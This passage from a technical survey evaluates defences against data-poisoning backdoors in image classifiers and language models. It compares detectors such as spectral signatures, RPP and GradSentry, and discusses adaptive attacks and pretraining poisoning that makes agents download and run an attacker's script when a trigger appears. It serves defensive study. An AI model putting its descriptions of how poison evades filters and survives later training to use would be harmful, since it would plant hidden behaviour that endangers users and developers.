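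Extending the line also magnifies small errors, because x and x′ are often close to each other but far from x*. In the numerical case, an answer 0.01 too low at the nearer point and 0.01 too high at the farther one would change the result from 5 to about 4.77, an error more than twenty times as large. In general, the error grows in proportion to n. By the theorem, if the model is within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs, the corrected answer is within δ of an honest one at every x*, except with a tiny probability. An attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. If the noise in the correct answers is harmless, a more elaborate version removes any systematic bias and slows the growth of the error.

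The number of questions doesn't increase with n, while learning a linear function from scratch would require a number of examples proportional to n. The basic method also needs no correctly labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove related results for polynomials and for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. They also show that no method of this kind can work for every data distribution.

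Photographs don't fit the assumptions of the linear method. Whether a picture shows a bird isn't a linear function of its pixels, and a point on the line between two photographs is usually a meaningless overlay. The theorem also needs inputs spread evenly over a region without holes or dents, but almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise, on which nobody expects an image classifier to be accurate. Even if the answers were linear, guaranteeing one to within 0.1 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, would require a model accurate to about 0.0000016 on most inputs. For a language model, the defender would first need a rule that relates the correct response to one prompt to those for random other prompts, and the linear and polynomial results don't supply one.

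## How do the methods fare against varied and adaptive attacks?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on attacks and settings they chose, and those choices can determine the outcome. SPECTRE found most of the poison in every attack on CIFAR-10 but none in four attacks on traffic signs. ABL worked when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned but missed almost all of the poison in a patch attack at 0.3%.

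A sound test of a defence needs several kinds of attack, including clean-label ones, at several poisoning rates, on more than one dataset and type of network. Researchers should fix every threshold before they see the results, because a defender who doesn't know the attack can't pick the threshold that works best against it. They should also run the defence on unpoisoned data, where every flagged sample is a false alarm. Along with detection rates, they should report attack success and clean accuracy after retraining or repair, since the defender wants a network that ignores the trigger and still classifies ordinary images.

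### What published tests leave out

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), examined 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all of them from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2018 and 2025. Most of the papers tried one to five attacks, usually mislabelled ones with a visible trigger. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full ImageNet collection, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. (In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that the 73% used *only* the two small datasets, but their introduction doesn't include that word.)

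Attack success was the most common measure, appearing in about 65% of papers from AI conferences and 80% from security conferences. Clean accuracy appeared in only 48% and 39%, respectively. About 5% of the papers gave running times, and most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model with no backdoor. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, although Abad and colleagues also write that researchers almost never test against such an attacker.

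### Sixteen defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences, including the plain spectral method and ABL, against five attacks in more than 3,000 experiments. The experiments used four types of network and the MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets. They kept each defence's default settings, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice, but they accept that this probably made several defences look worse than they are.

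The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and networks. Spectral signatures is the method of Tran and colleagues. Metasift works on the data before training, PDB intervenes during training, and NAD and AIBD work on a trained network. The poisoning rates are shares of the whole dataset:

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy, no poison |
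|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| AIBD | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.4% | 23.1% | 3.6% |

AIBD is the best defence when judged by attack success at 0.5%, but it leaves a network that classifies less than 4% of ordinary images correctly, even when there was no attack.

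The spectral method's results get worse as the poisoning rate rises, partly because the attacks get stronger. Its main assumption, that most images in a class are clean, also fails at three of the four rates (1%, 5% and 20%). Relabelled images make up a third of a CIFAR-100 target class at a rate of 0.5%, half at 1% and five-sixths at 5%. The averages at different rates cover different sets of attacks. Abad and colleagues couldn't run the clean-label attack, Narcissus, at 5% or 20%, because poisoning every image in the target class would reach only 1% of the dataset.

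The ranking changes on ImageNet. Metasift was the only defence that kept attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. NAD severely damaged clean accuracy, and PDB failed altogether. A defender who chose a method based on the CIFAR-100 results would have rejected Metasift.

Results also depend on the type of network. On CIFAR-100, the Trap and Replace defence cut attack success to about 7% on one convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer. Success against difficult attacks also does not guarantee success against easy ones. One clustering defence left the ordinary patch attack working 93.8% of the time.

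Some differences between methods may be due to chance. Abad and colleagues repeated the patch attack ten times on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. Many comparisons in earlier sections use one to three networks per attack.

### Ten attacks and thirteen detectors

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared their own detector with 12 earlier ones against ten attacks. They ran official implementations where they could and kept the recommended settings. The table gives part of their results for the ordinary, balanced version of CIFAR-10. In each cell, the first figure is the share of poisoned samples that the method caught, and the second is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flagged. BadNets is the ordinary patch attack, WaNet warps the image slightly, and Narcissus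 is a clean-label attack. Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend are attacks by Qi and colleagues that aim to hide poison in the representations:

| Method | BadNets | WaNet | Adaptive-Patch | Adaptive-Blend | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 59.6% / 8.8% | 85.9% / 6.7% | 83.6% / 8.2% | 12.1% / 8.5% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 91.7% / 6.6% | 88.0% / 9.3% | 9.3% / 26.7% |
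| ABL | 86.4% / 3.9% | 78.6% / 8.2% | 55.8% / 3.6% | 50.2% / 3.9% | 1.8% / 2.8% |
| ASSET | 89.9% / 17.8% | 93.0% / 11.7% | 55.7% / 21.3% | 80.3% / 10.6% | 92.1% / 4.3% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 93.7% / 6.5% | 92.2% / 6.0% | 89.0% / 10.4% | 96.1% / 19.6% |

Tests on BadNets alone would favor activation clustering over ASSET. On that attack, activation clustering catches more of the poison and wrongly flags about 1,400 clean images, compared with about 8,900 for ASSET. ASSET does better against Narcissus, where activation clustering is worse than choosing images at random because it flags a smaller share of the poisoned samples than of the clean ones.

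Clean labels may explain part of this failure. A Narcissus image is a real picture of the target class, so its representation may stay close to those of other pictures in the class. But clean labels can't explain all of it, because the spectral method caught 61.3% of the poison in Sleeper Agent, which also uses them.

RPP had the highest average detection rate over the ten attacks, 94.9%, and flagged 9.1% of clean samples. TED, an earlier detector that follows each sample through the network's layers, did only slightly worse, with an average detection rate of 90.9% and 9.9% of clean samples flagged.

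The comparison has several weaknesses. Lin and colleagues report only detection rates, so their results don't show whether retraining would remove the backdoors. They say that each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time but don't give the poisoning rate, so readers can't work out how many poisoned images each method missed. The comparison also doesn't include an unpoisoned dataset.

All ten attacks also send triggered images to a single target class. Hou and colleagues relaxed this restriction on CIFAR-10, using two triggers, a patch and a warp. For each trigger, they trained networks with the poisoned images labelled in three ways: as a single target class, as the class after the true one, or at random. During the first ten epochs, attack success rose quickly towards 100% only in the single-target versions. In the other four attacks it stayed below clean accuracy, and with random labels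 it was close to zero. Methods such as ABL look for samples that the network learns unusually early, and these four attacks produce few of them.

### How RPP works

RPP, short for randomised probability perturbation, relies on a trigger being hard to disturb. Random noise can easily hide a bird's feathers, but attackers design triggers to work reliably, so a triggered image should keep nearly the same prediction. The method needs a small clean reference set, by default 100 images in total:

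1. Train a network on the suspect data until it has learned the backdoor, if there is one.
2. Add random noise to an image and record the largest change in the probability of any class. Do this three times and average the results.
3. Score the clean reference images in the same way, and take roughly the lowest 5% of their scores as the threshold. With 100 images, this is the sixth-lowest score.
4. Flag every training image whose score is at or below the threshold.

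In symbols, the score of an image x is

(1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|,

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, the εⱼ are the random noise patterns and J is 3. Suppose the network gives a triggered aeroplane a 99% probability of being a bird, and the three noisy copies 98%, 97% and 96%. If no other class changes by more, the score is 0.02. A real bird whose probability falls from 95% to 60%, 50% and 40% scores 0.45.

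RPP evaluates each image separately, so it doesn't need the poisoned images to cluster together or be a minority, but the network must have learned the trigger. On balanced CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, it detected 88.1% of the poisoned images when the network had trained for 20 epochs and 98.5% after 100.

### What RPP's certificate guarantees

Lin and colleagues prove one statement about false alarms and present another about detection. The statement about false alarms is that RPP flags a new clean image with a probability of at most

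α + 1/(n + 1),

where α is the chosen 5% and n is the number of reference images. For 100 images the limit is 6.0%. The argument is simple. If the new image and the reference images come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101, and RPP flags it only if it is among the lowest six.

In the comparison above, RPP flagged more than 6% of clean images in seven of the ten attacks, and 19.6% with Narcissus. An unlucky choice of reference images can't easily explain that rate, because it should shift the rate by only about two percentage points. A likelier reason is that the network had trained on the inspected images but not on the reference images. Networks tend to be more certain about images they have trained on, so noise changes those predictions less. The 6% limit held when Lin and colleagues tested it, but they drew both the reference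 images and the test images from a held-out pool of clean images. Even if the limit holds, RPP should flag roughly 3,000 images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

The statement about detection concerns the size of the trigger. Let ‖δ‖ be the length of the change that the trigger makes to the pixels, σ the strength of the noise, p the probability of the target class for the triggered image, and q the threshold. Let p̄ be an upper limit on how often the network assigns noisy copies of the untriggered image to the target class. Lin and colleagues state that RPP is certain to detect the poisoned image if

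‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − q) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, such as −1.645 for 5% and 1.645 for 95%.

Their proof establishes the converse. It shows that the score of the triggered image is at least

p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ).

RPP flags images with low scores, so guaranteeing detection would require an upper limit on the score, but the proof gives a lower limit. Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.04 and p̄ = 0.05, which makes the required trigger length 3.29. For a trigger of length 2, the score is at least 0.35, far above the threshold, so RPP is certain to miss it. For a trigger of length 5, the lower limit is below zero, so RPP may or may not flag the image. The proof therefore shows that RPP misses triggers that are too small, but doesn't guarantee that it catches any larger ones. A defender also couldn't check the length condition without knowing the trigger.

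This error doesn't affect the measured detection rates, but it means the evidence that RPP can find poison is experimental, as it is for competing methods.

### Classes of unequal size

Real datasets often have far more examples of some classes than of others. Lin and colleagues reproduced this by shrinking nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and using the large class as the target. The share of BadNets poison that each method caught changed as follows:

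| Ratio of largest class to smallest | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ASSET | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% | 97.8% | 89.9% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 56.1% | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 35.2% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 29.7% | 39.2% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.3% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the detectors' reliance on whole-class statistics, which large classes dominate. But the poison may also have become much rarer within the target class. At a ratio of 200, the target class has 5,000 of the 5,225 images, and the other classes have 25 each. If the attacker poisons 0.3% of the dataset, as in several of the paper's other experiments, that is about 16 images, or 0.3% of the target class. In the balanced dataset, the same rate gives 150 images, or about 3% of the class. The spectral method should fail with only 16 poisoned images,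 whatever the sizes of the other classes.

Such a small amount of poison can still be dangerous. On a version of MNIST with a class imbalance ratio of 200, 18 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 95%. The small classes had only about 30 genuine images each, so the network had little else to learn them from. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments on balanced CIFAR-10, 15 poisoned images had almost no effect, but a defender with unequal classes can't assume that 15 missed images are harmless.

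RPP also weakens as the imbalance grows. At an imbalance ratio of 200, it caught between 41.5% and 83.3% of the poisoned samples, depending on the attack. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes naturally differ in size, it caught 74.8% to 87.1% of the poisoned images across six attacks and wrongly flagged 10.9% to 24.3% of the clean ones.

### Poison that resembles the target class

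The hidden-trigger attack described at the start makes poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class. Saha and colleagues tested the plain spectral method against it on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned and 800 clean images in each target class. They applied the method to the class they knew was poisoned and removed the 135 images with the highest scores. For eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed images were poisoned. For the other two, 8 and 55 were.

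Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so the method did worse than chance for nine pairs. The poisoned images must have been near the middle of the class along the first principal direction. The training set-up may have contributed. The victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, so training could not amplify the trigger's effect on the representations as it does when a victim trains the whole network.

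PiDAn found 95.8% of the poison in the same kind of attack, but its test used 400 poisoned images per 800 clean ones.

### When the attacker knows the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and tries to get past it. Wang and colleagues tested PiDAn against an existing attack that poisons 5% of the training samples and adds a penalty during training whenever another network can tell the poisoned representations from the clean ones. As the penalty increased, PiDAn's anomaly index for the target class fell but stayed above the alarm threshold of 3. The attacked network also became much less accurate at the strongest settings. They write that accuracy decreased "around 20%", which could mean to 20% or by 20%. A customer who measured accuracy on clean data might reject such a network without running any detector.

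This is evidence that PiDAn can withstand one general way of merging the two groups, and that the attacker loses accuracy by pushing this approach further. The test was severe in that the attacker controlled the training, which PiDAn assumes does not happen. But it was mild in two other ways. The attack targets differences between representations in general, rather than the residuals and weights that PiDAn calculates. Poisoning 5% of the whole training set also means that a much larger share of the target class is poisoned, which makes PiDAn's task easier.

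The same paper contains a simpler way to evade the detector, as described earlier. An attacker who adds less poison can avoid an alarm and still have a backdoor that works most of the time. Withstanding one adaptive attack therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence will withstand others, while a single successful attack is enough to show that it can fail. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows what type of defence to expect can target the assumption it depends on.

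A test is more informative if the attack targets the detector's own score and still produces a useful backdoor. In the test of Beatrix described earlier, about half of the triggered images escaped detection under such an attack, and clean accuracy fell slightly.

Lin and colleagues also aimed two attacks at RPP's score. One used weaker triggers and made up for them by poisoning 10% of the dataset. The other mixed mislabelled and correctly labelled poison to make predictions less stable under noise. These are the shares of poisoned and clean samples that RPP flagged on CIFAR-10:

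| Ratio of largest class to smallest | Weaker triggers | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% / 15.9% | 90.0% / 6.8% |
| 2 | 92.0% / 12.4% | 81.5% / 13.1% |
| 100 | 71.0% / 22.8% | 61.8% / 16.9% |
| 200 | 46.5% / 23.0% | 59.7% / 26.4% |

RPP does well against weaker triggers on balanced data, missing about 15 of 5,000 poisoned images. At an imbalance ratio of 2, the dataset has 27,500 images and RPP misses about 220 of the 2,750 poisoned ones. Lin and colleagues didn't retrain the network, so it is unclear whether so few missed images would reinstall the backdoor. They describe the attacks as representative and don't claim that RPP resists every attacker who knows how it works.

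### Why do attacks on latent separability look weaker here?

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), an earlier version of Qi, Xie and colleagues' paper on the latent separability assumption, reports that the Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend attacks defeat detectors that rely on clean and poisoned samples having separate representations. But in Lin and colleagues' comparison, the spectral method and activation clustering caught between 83.6% and 91.7% of the poisoned samples from these two attacks.

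One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues required every attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Weakening the link between the trigger and the target class helps hide the poison, but it usually makes the attack succeed less often. In the tests of the prototype-based defence described earlier, Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 51% of the time with 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. To exceed 90%, Lin and colleagues probably used more poison, a stronger trigger or fewer cover samples, any of which could make the two groups easier to separate.

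The spectral method's false alarms allow a rough estimate of how much poison Lin and colleagues used. If the method removed 1.5 times the number of poisoned images from each of the ten classes, as in the original procedure, its results imply about 240 poisoned images for Adaptive-Patch and 290 for Adaptive-Blend. That is 0.5% to 0.6% of the dataset, around twice the rate at which Adaptive-Blend reached 51%. The estimate would be far too low if the method removed images only from the target class. Lin and colleagues don't describe the cover samples or trigger strength, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

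The high detection rates also disappear after a small change to the dataset. When the largest class was only twice the size of the others, the spectral method's detection rate fell from 85.9% to 11.7% for Adaptive-Patch and from 83.6% to 16.1% for Adaptive-Blend. Activation clustering's rate fell to about 21% for both attacks. At the same ratio, both methods still detected more than half of the poisoned samples for BadNets, so the adaptive attacks probably left much less separation between poisoned and clean samples to begin with.

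## Do these methods carry over to language models?

Most of the detectors described so far rely on a fixed list of classes and on training that takes little enough compute to repeat. Language models usually meet neither condition. Developers first *pretrain* the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of prompts and responses, and often use reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

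A web page has no class label, so the defender has to search the whole collection at once or sort it by something like topic, and the attacker can spread the poison over many topics. SCAn and SPECTRE test each class in turn as a possible target, but a language model's outputs are open-ended. A backdoor might make the model repeat one sentence, switch to German or write insecure code, so the defender can't test every possible target.

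Repeating the training also takes a lot of computation. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) needed 4.5 days on 16 high-end processors to pretrain a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), but less than eight hours on eight processors to fine-tune it. The largest commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger. Filtering the text before pretraining would avoid training twice, but the spectral methods need a network that has already learned the trigger.

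### A few hundred documents among millions

If one document in a million is poisoned, the sufficient condition for spectral detection requires a gap of √(6/10⁻⁶), or about 2,450 standard deviations. An attack on a large model can work at roughly that poisoning rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

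The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The required gap grows with the square root of the amount of clean text, so it is more than four times as large for the largest model as for the smallest.

The condition is stricter than necessary, but the random-matrix formula used earlier also gives a discouraging result. If ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data contained about 155 million of them. With representations of 4,096 numbers and equal variance in every direction, the poison would leave a trace in the first principal direction only if the gap exceeded about 56 standard deviations. A gap of that size would add only half a percent to the variance along that direction. A natural group that makes up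 1% of the documents, such as recipes, would add as much with a gap of 0.7 standard deviations.

Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, which is an easy behaviour to plant, and measured the backdoor straight after pretraining. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour and also put their models through the later stages of training. These models were agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and the trigger made them download and run a script from the attacker's server.

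With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, these are the attack success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first three columns count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command:

| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After training on human preferences | After reinforcement learning | Per attempt, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
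| String of ten rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The later training, all on clean data, barely affected the file-path backdoor. Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes sense if an agent meets the trigger repeatedly, but any single attempt is much less likely to succeed. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

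The file-path trigger is also hard to filter out. It can occur naturally on a victim's computer, and it worked just as well with paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents. Those documents described the rule in ordinary prose, such as a manual page or a forum answer, on thousands of topics. Poisoned documents that showed an assistant obeying the trigger in a chat were much less effective, reaching 3.2% on the same measure. An attacker therefore doesn't need documents that look alike, which would be easier to detect.

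This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was only 1.4%, measured in a single training run. The finding that 250 documents are enough may therefore not apply to complicated behaviours that must survive later training.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data

The methods in this report are better suited to fine-tuning data. If 250 samples in a set of 10,000 are poisoned, the sufficient condition requires a gap of about 15 standard deviations instead of thousands, and fine-tuning again is practical for the defender. But the attacker doesn't need a large share here either. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, not their share.

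The spectral method needed several changes to work on models that summarise computer code. Le and colleagues build on an earlier adaptation that takes representations from the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the code, and scores each sample along ten or more directions instead of one. They also remove a fixed 10% or 15% of the data, whatever the poisoning rate. Representations from CodeBERT worked better against triggers that insert fixed or semi-random code, while those from CodeT5 worked better against triggers adapted to each program.

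Le and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model, with 1% of the data poisoned, again choosing settings to suit the attack:

| Trigger | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, chosen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to each program | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Semi-random code | 100% | 50% |
| Fixed code | 100% | 100% |

In every case, at least 99.9% of the samples left after filtering were clean, which implies that the method had removed more than 90% of the poison. The fixed trigger still worked every time. All the success rates are multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have included very few triggered examples.

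Le and colleagues suggest choosing a defence's settings by the share of retained samples that are clean, which avoids retraining after every choice. Across their experiments, this share had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how well the defence worked, compared with 0.31 for the share of poisoned samples found. But computing either share requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so the measure is more useful to researchers than to defenders.

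Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each sample separately. They compute its *gradient*, the change to the weights that would most quickly lower the loss on that sample, for the layer that turns representations into tokens. The gradient is a matrix, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure its strength in different directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares pⱼ, and calculates

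H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.

H is 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The method flags samples with a high H. If the scores have two peaks, it sets the threshold in the gap between them. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model must learn both the ordinary task and the trigger from a poisoned sample, which spreads the sample's gradient over more directions.

GradSentry was tested on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger and 10% of the samples poisoned. It found every poisoned sample and reduced attack success to zero in all 16 tests. It also flagged many clean samples. On WebQA, one of the datasets, only slightly more than half of the flagged samples were poisoned.

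CUBE, which clusters representations, also reduced attack success to zero in all 16 tests, though on WebQA it flagged nearly two clean samples for every poisoned one. GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, missed about 11% of the poisoned samples on WebQA, but the attacks still failed on models trained on the remaining data.

These results may depend on the attacks, which all added the same sentence with a malicious link to the answer. The gradient for this layer sums one term for each token the model has to predict, and each term adds at most one direction. If the loss covers only the answer, a two-token answer can't give an H above 0.25, but adding a ten-token sentence raises the limit to about 0.9. GradSentry may therefore be partly measuring answer length, which would make it less useful where clean answers are long or the attacker's output is short.

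A repeated output can also be visible in the text itself. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups responses by the words they contain and finds that poisoned responses cluster together while clean ones stay scattered. The shared response substitutes for the missing class label, but there is no shared response when an attacker wants insecure code written differently for each request.

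All of these methods identify poisoned samples, and they require the fine-tuning data but not the trigger. They would be hard to use on pretraining text even if they ranked documents well. GradSentry's results on WebQA imply that it flagged about 9% of clean samples. At that rate, a defender would discard about 14 million clean documents to find 250 poisoned ones in a set of 155 million.

### Watching the activations

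A defender without the training data can use an *activation probe*, a simple classifier of the model's internal activations, to monitor the model while it runs. To build one, the defender collects pairs of texts that contrast good and bad behaviour, and finds a direction v that separates their activations. The score of a new prompt with activations h is v · h. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes how to rebuild a well-known 2024 probe of this kind using pairs that don't mention any trigger.

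*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when backdoored models were about to misbehave. It warns that the signal may not carry over to a different family of models, or to a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade a known probe.

A probe blocks or flags an input. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because the attacker supplies it, but does need access to the activations and some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. Using a probe to check a model before release is harder, since the backdoor stays inactive until someone enters the trigger. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. A threshold that passes 99% of ordinary prompts will raise 10,000 false alarms for every million of them.

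Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ToxScreen* that a backdoor's direction often doesn't match the one associated with the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the language from English to French or German. It split the activations into many separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But these features didn't necessarily control the language switch, so a good probe may not provide the right direction to remove from the weights.

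*ConfGuard* (2025) monitors the output instead. A backdoored model tends to produce the attacker's sentence with unusually high and steady confidence in every token, and ConfGuard scans for runs of such tokens. It is therefore best suited to backdoors with a fixed response.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

A defender who has downloaded a model may want to know whether to use it at all. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million two-token phrases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data:

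1. Give the model nothing except the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned samples, trigger included.
2. Group outputs that share strings of characters, and keep the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Put each one in front of three simple questions and score the model's reaction.
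4. Put the ten best candidates in front of 24 other questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The score in step 3 is, apart from penalties for empty or repetitive outputs,

L = γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate, H is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and D is the log probability that it still assigns to its normal answer. A real trigger should make all three low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question and then gives a predictable answer unlike its usual one.

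The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed insult after the trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

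Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the search, but step 4 needs a way to recognise a suspicious change. They used the similarity of the answers to detect the insult and a separate code-analysis tool to detect insecure code, so another kind of backdoor might need another test. Microsoft's accompanying article, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says that the scanner requires the model's weights, works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and should be only one part of a defence.

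The scanner's first step is a weak point when the trigger is an idea instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test was partial because it used one setting for choosing tokens instead of the scanner's 510.

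Hughes and colleagues give the defender more information. In their benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as obeying harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one and instead found *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

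Trying single tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, and in one model 97% of random candidates also produced the behaviour, so coming first meant little.

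To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, the paper measures how a candidate trigger affects the link between the input and the weights. Let B be the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, x the input and θ the weights. The measure is the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x with the candidate present, divided by the largest singular value without it. Most planted triggers gave ratios below 0.8, while most jailbreaks gave higher ones. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.7 in its method section and 0.8 in its results, so it isn't clear that a defender would have chosen the right value in advance.

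Triggers based on meaning remain hard to find, even for a defender who knows the backdoor's behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known behaviour to find triggers such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The backdoors in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study and in ToxScreen came from fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a scanner would find one planted in pretraining. Prompting a model with the marker that opens a user's turn tends to make it reproduce fine-tuning samples, whereas Hu and colleagues' poison consisted of ordinary documents. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, limiting its permissions and requiring a person to approve risky actions. This requires knowing which actions are dangerous, but not what triggers them. Such checks can stop a command that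 downloads and runs an unknown script, but a subtle flaw in otherwise useful code would be much harder to catch.
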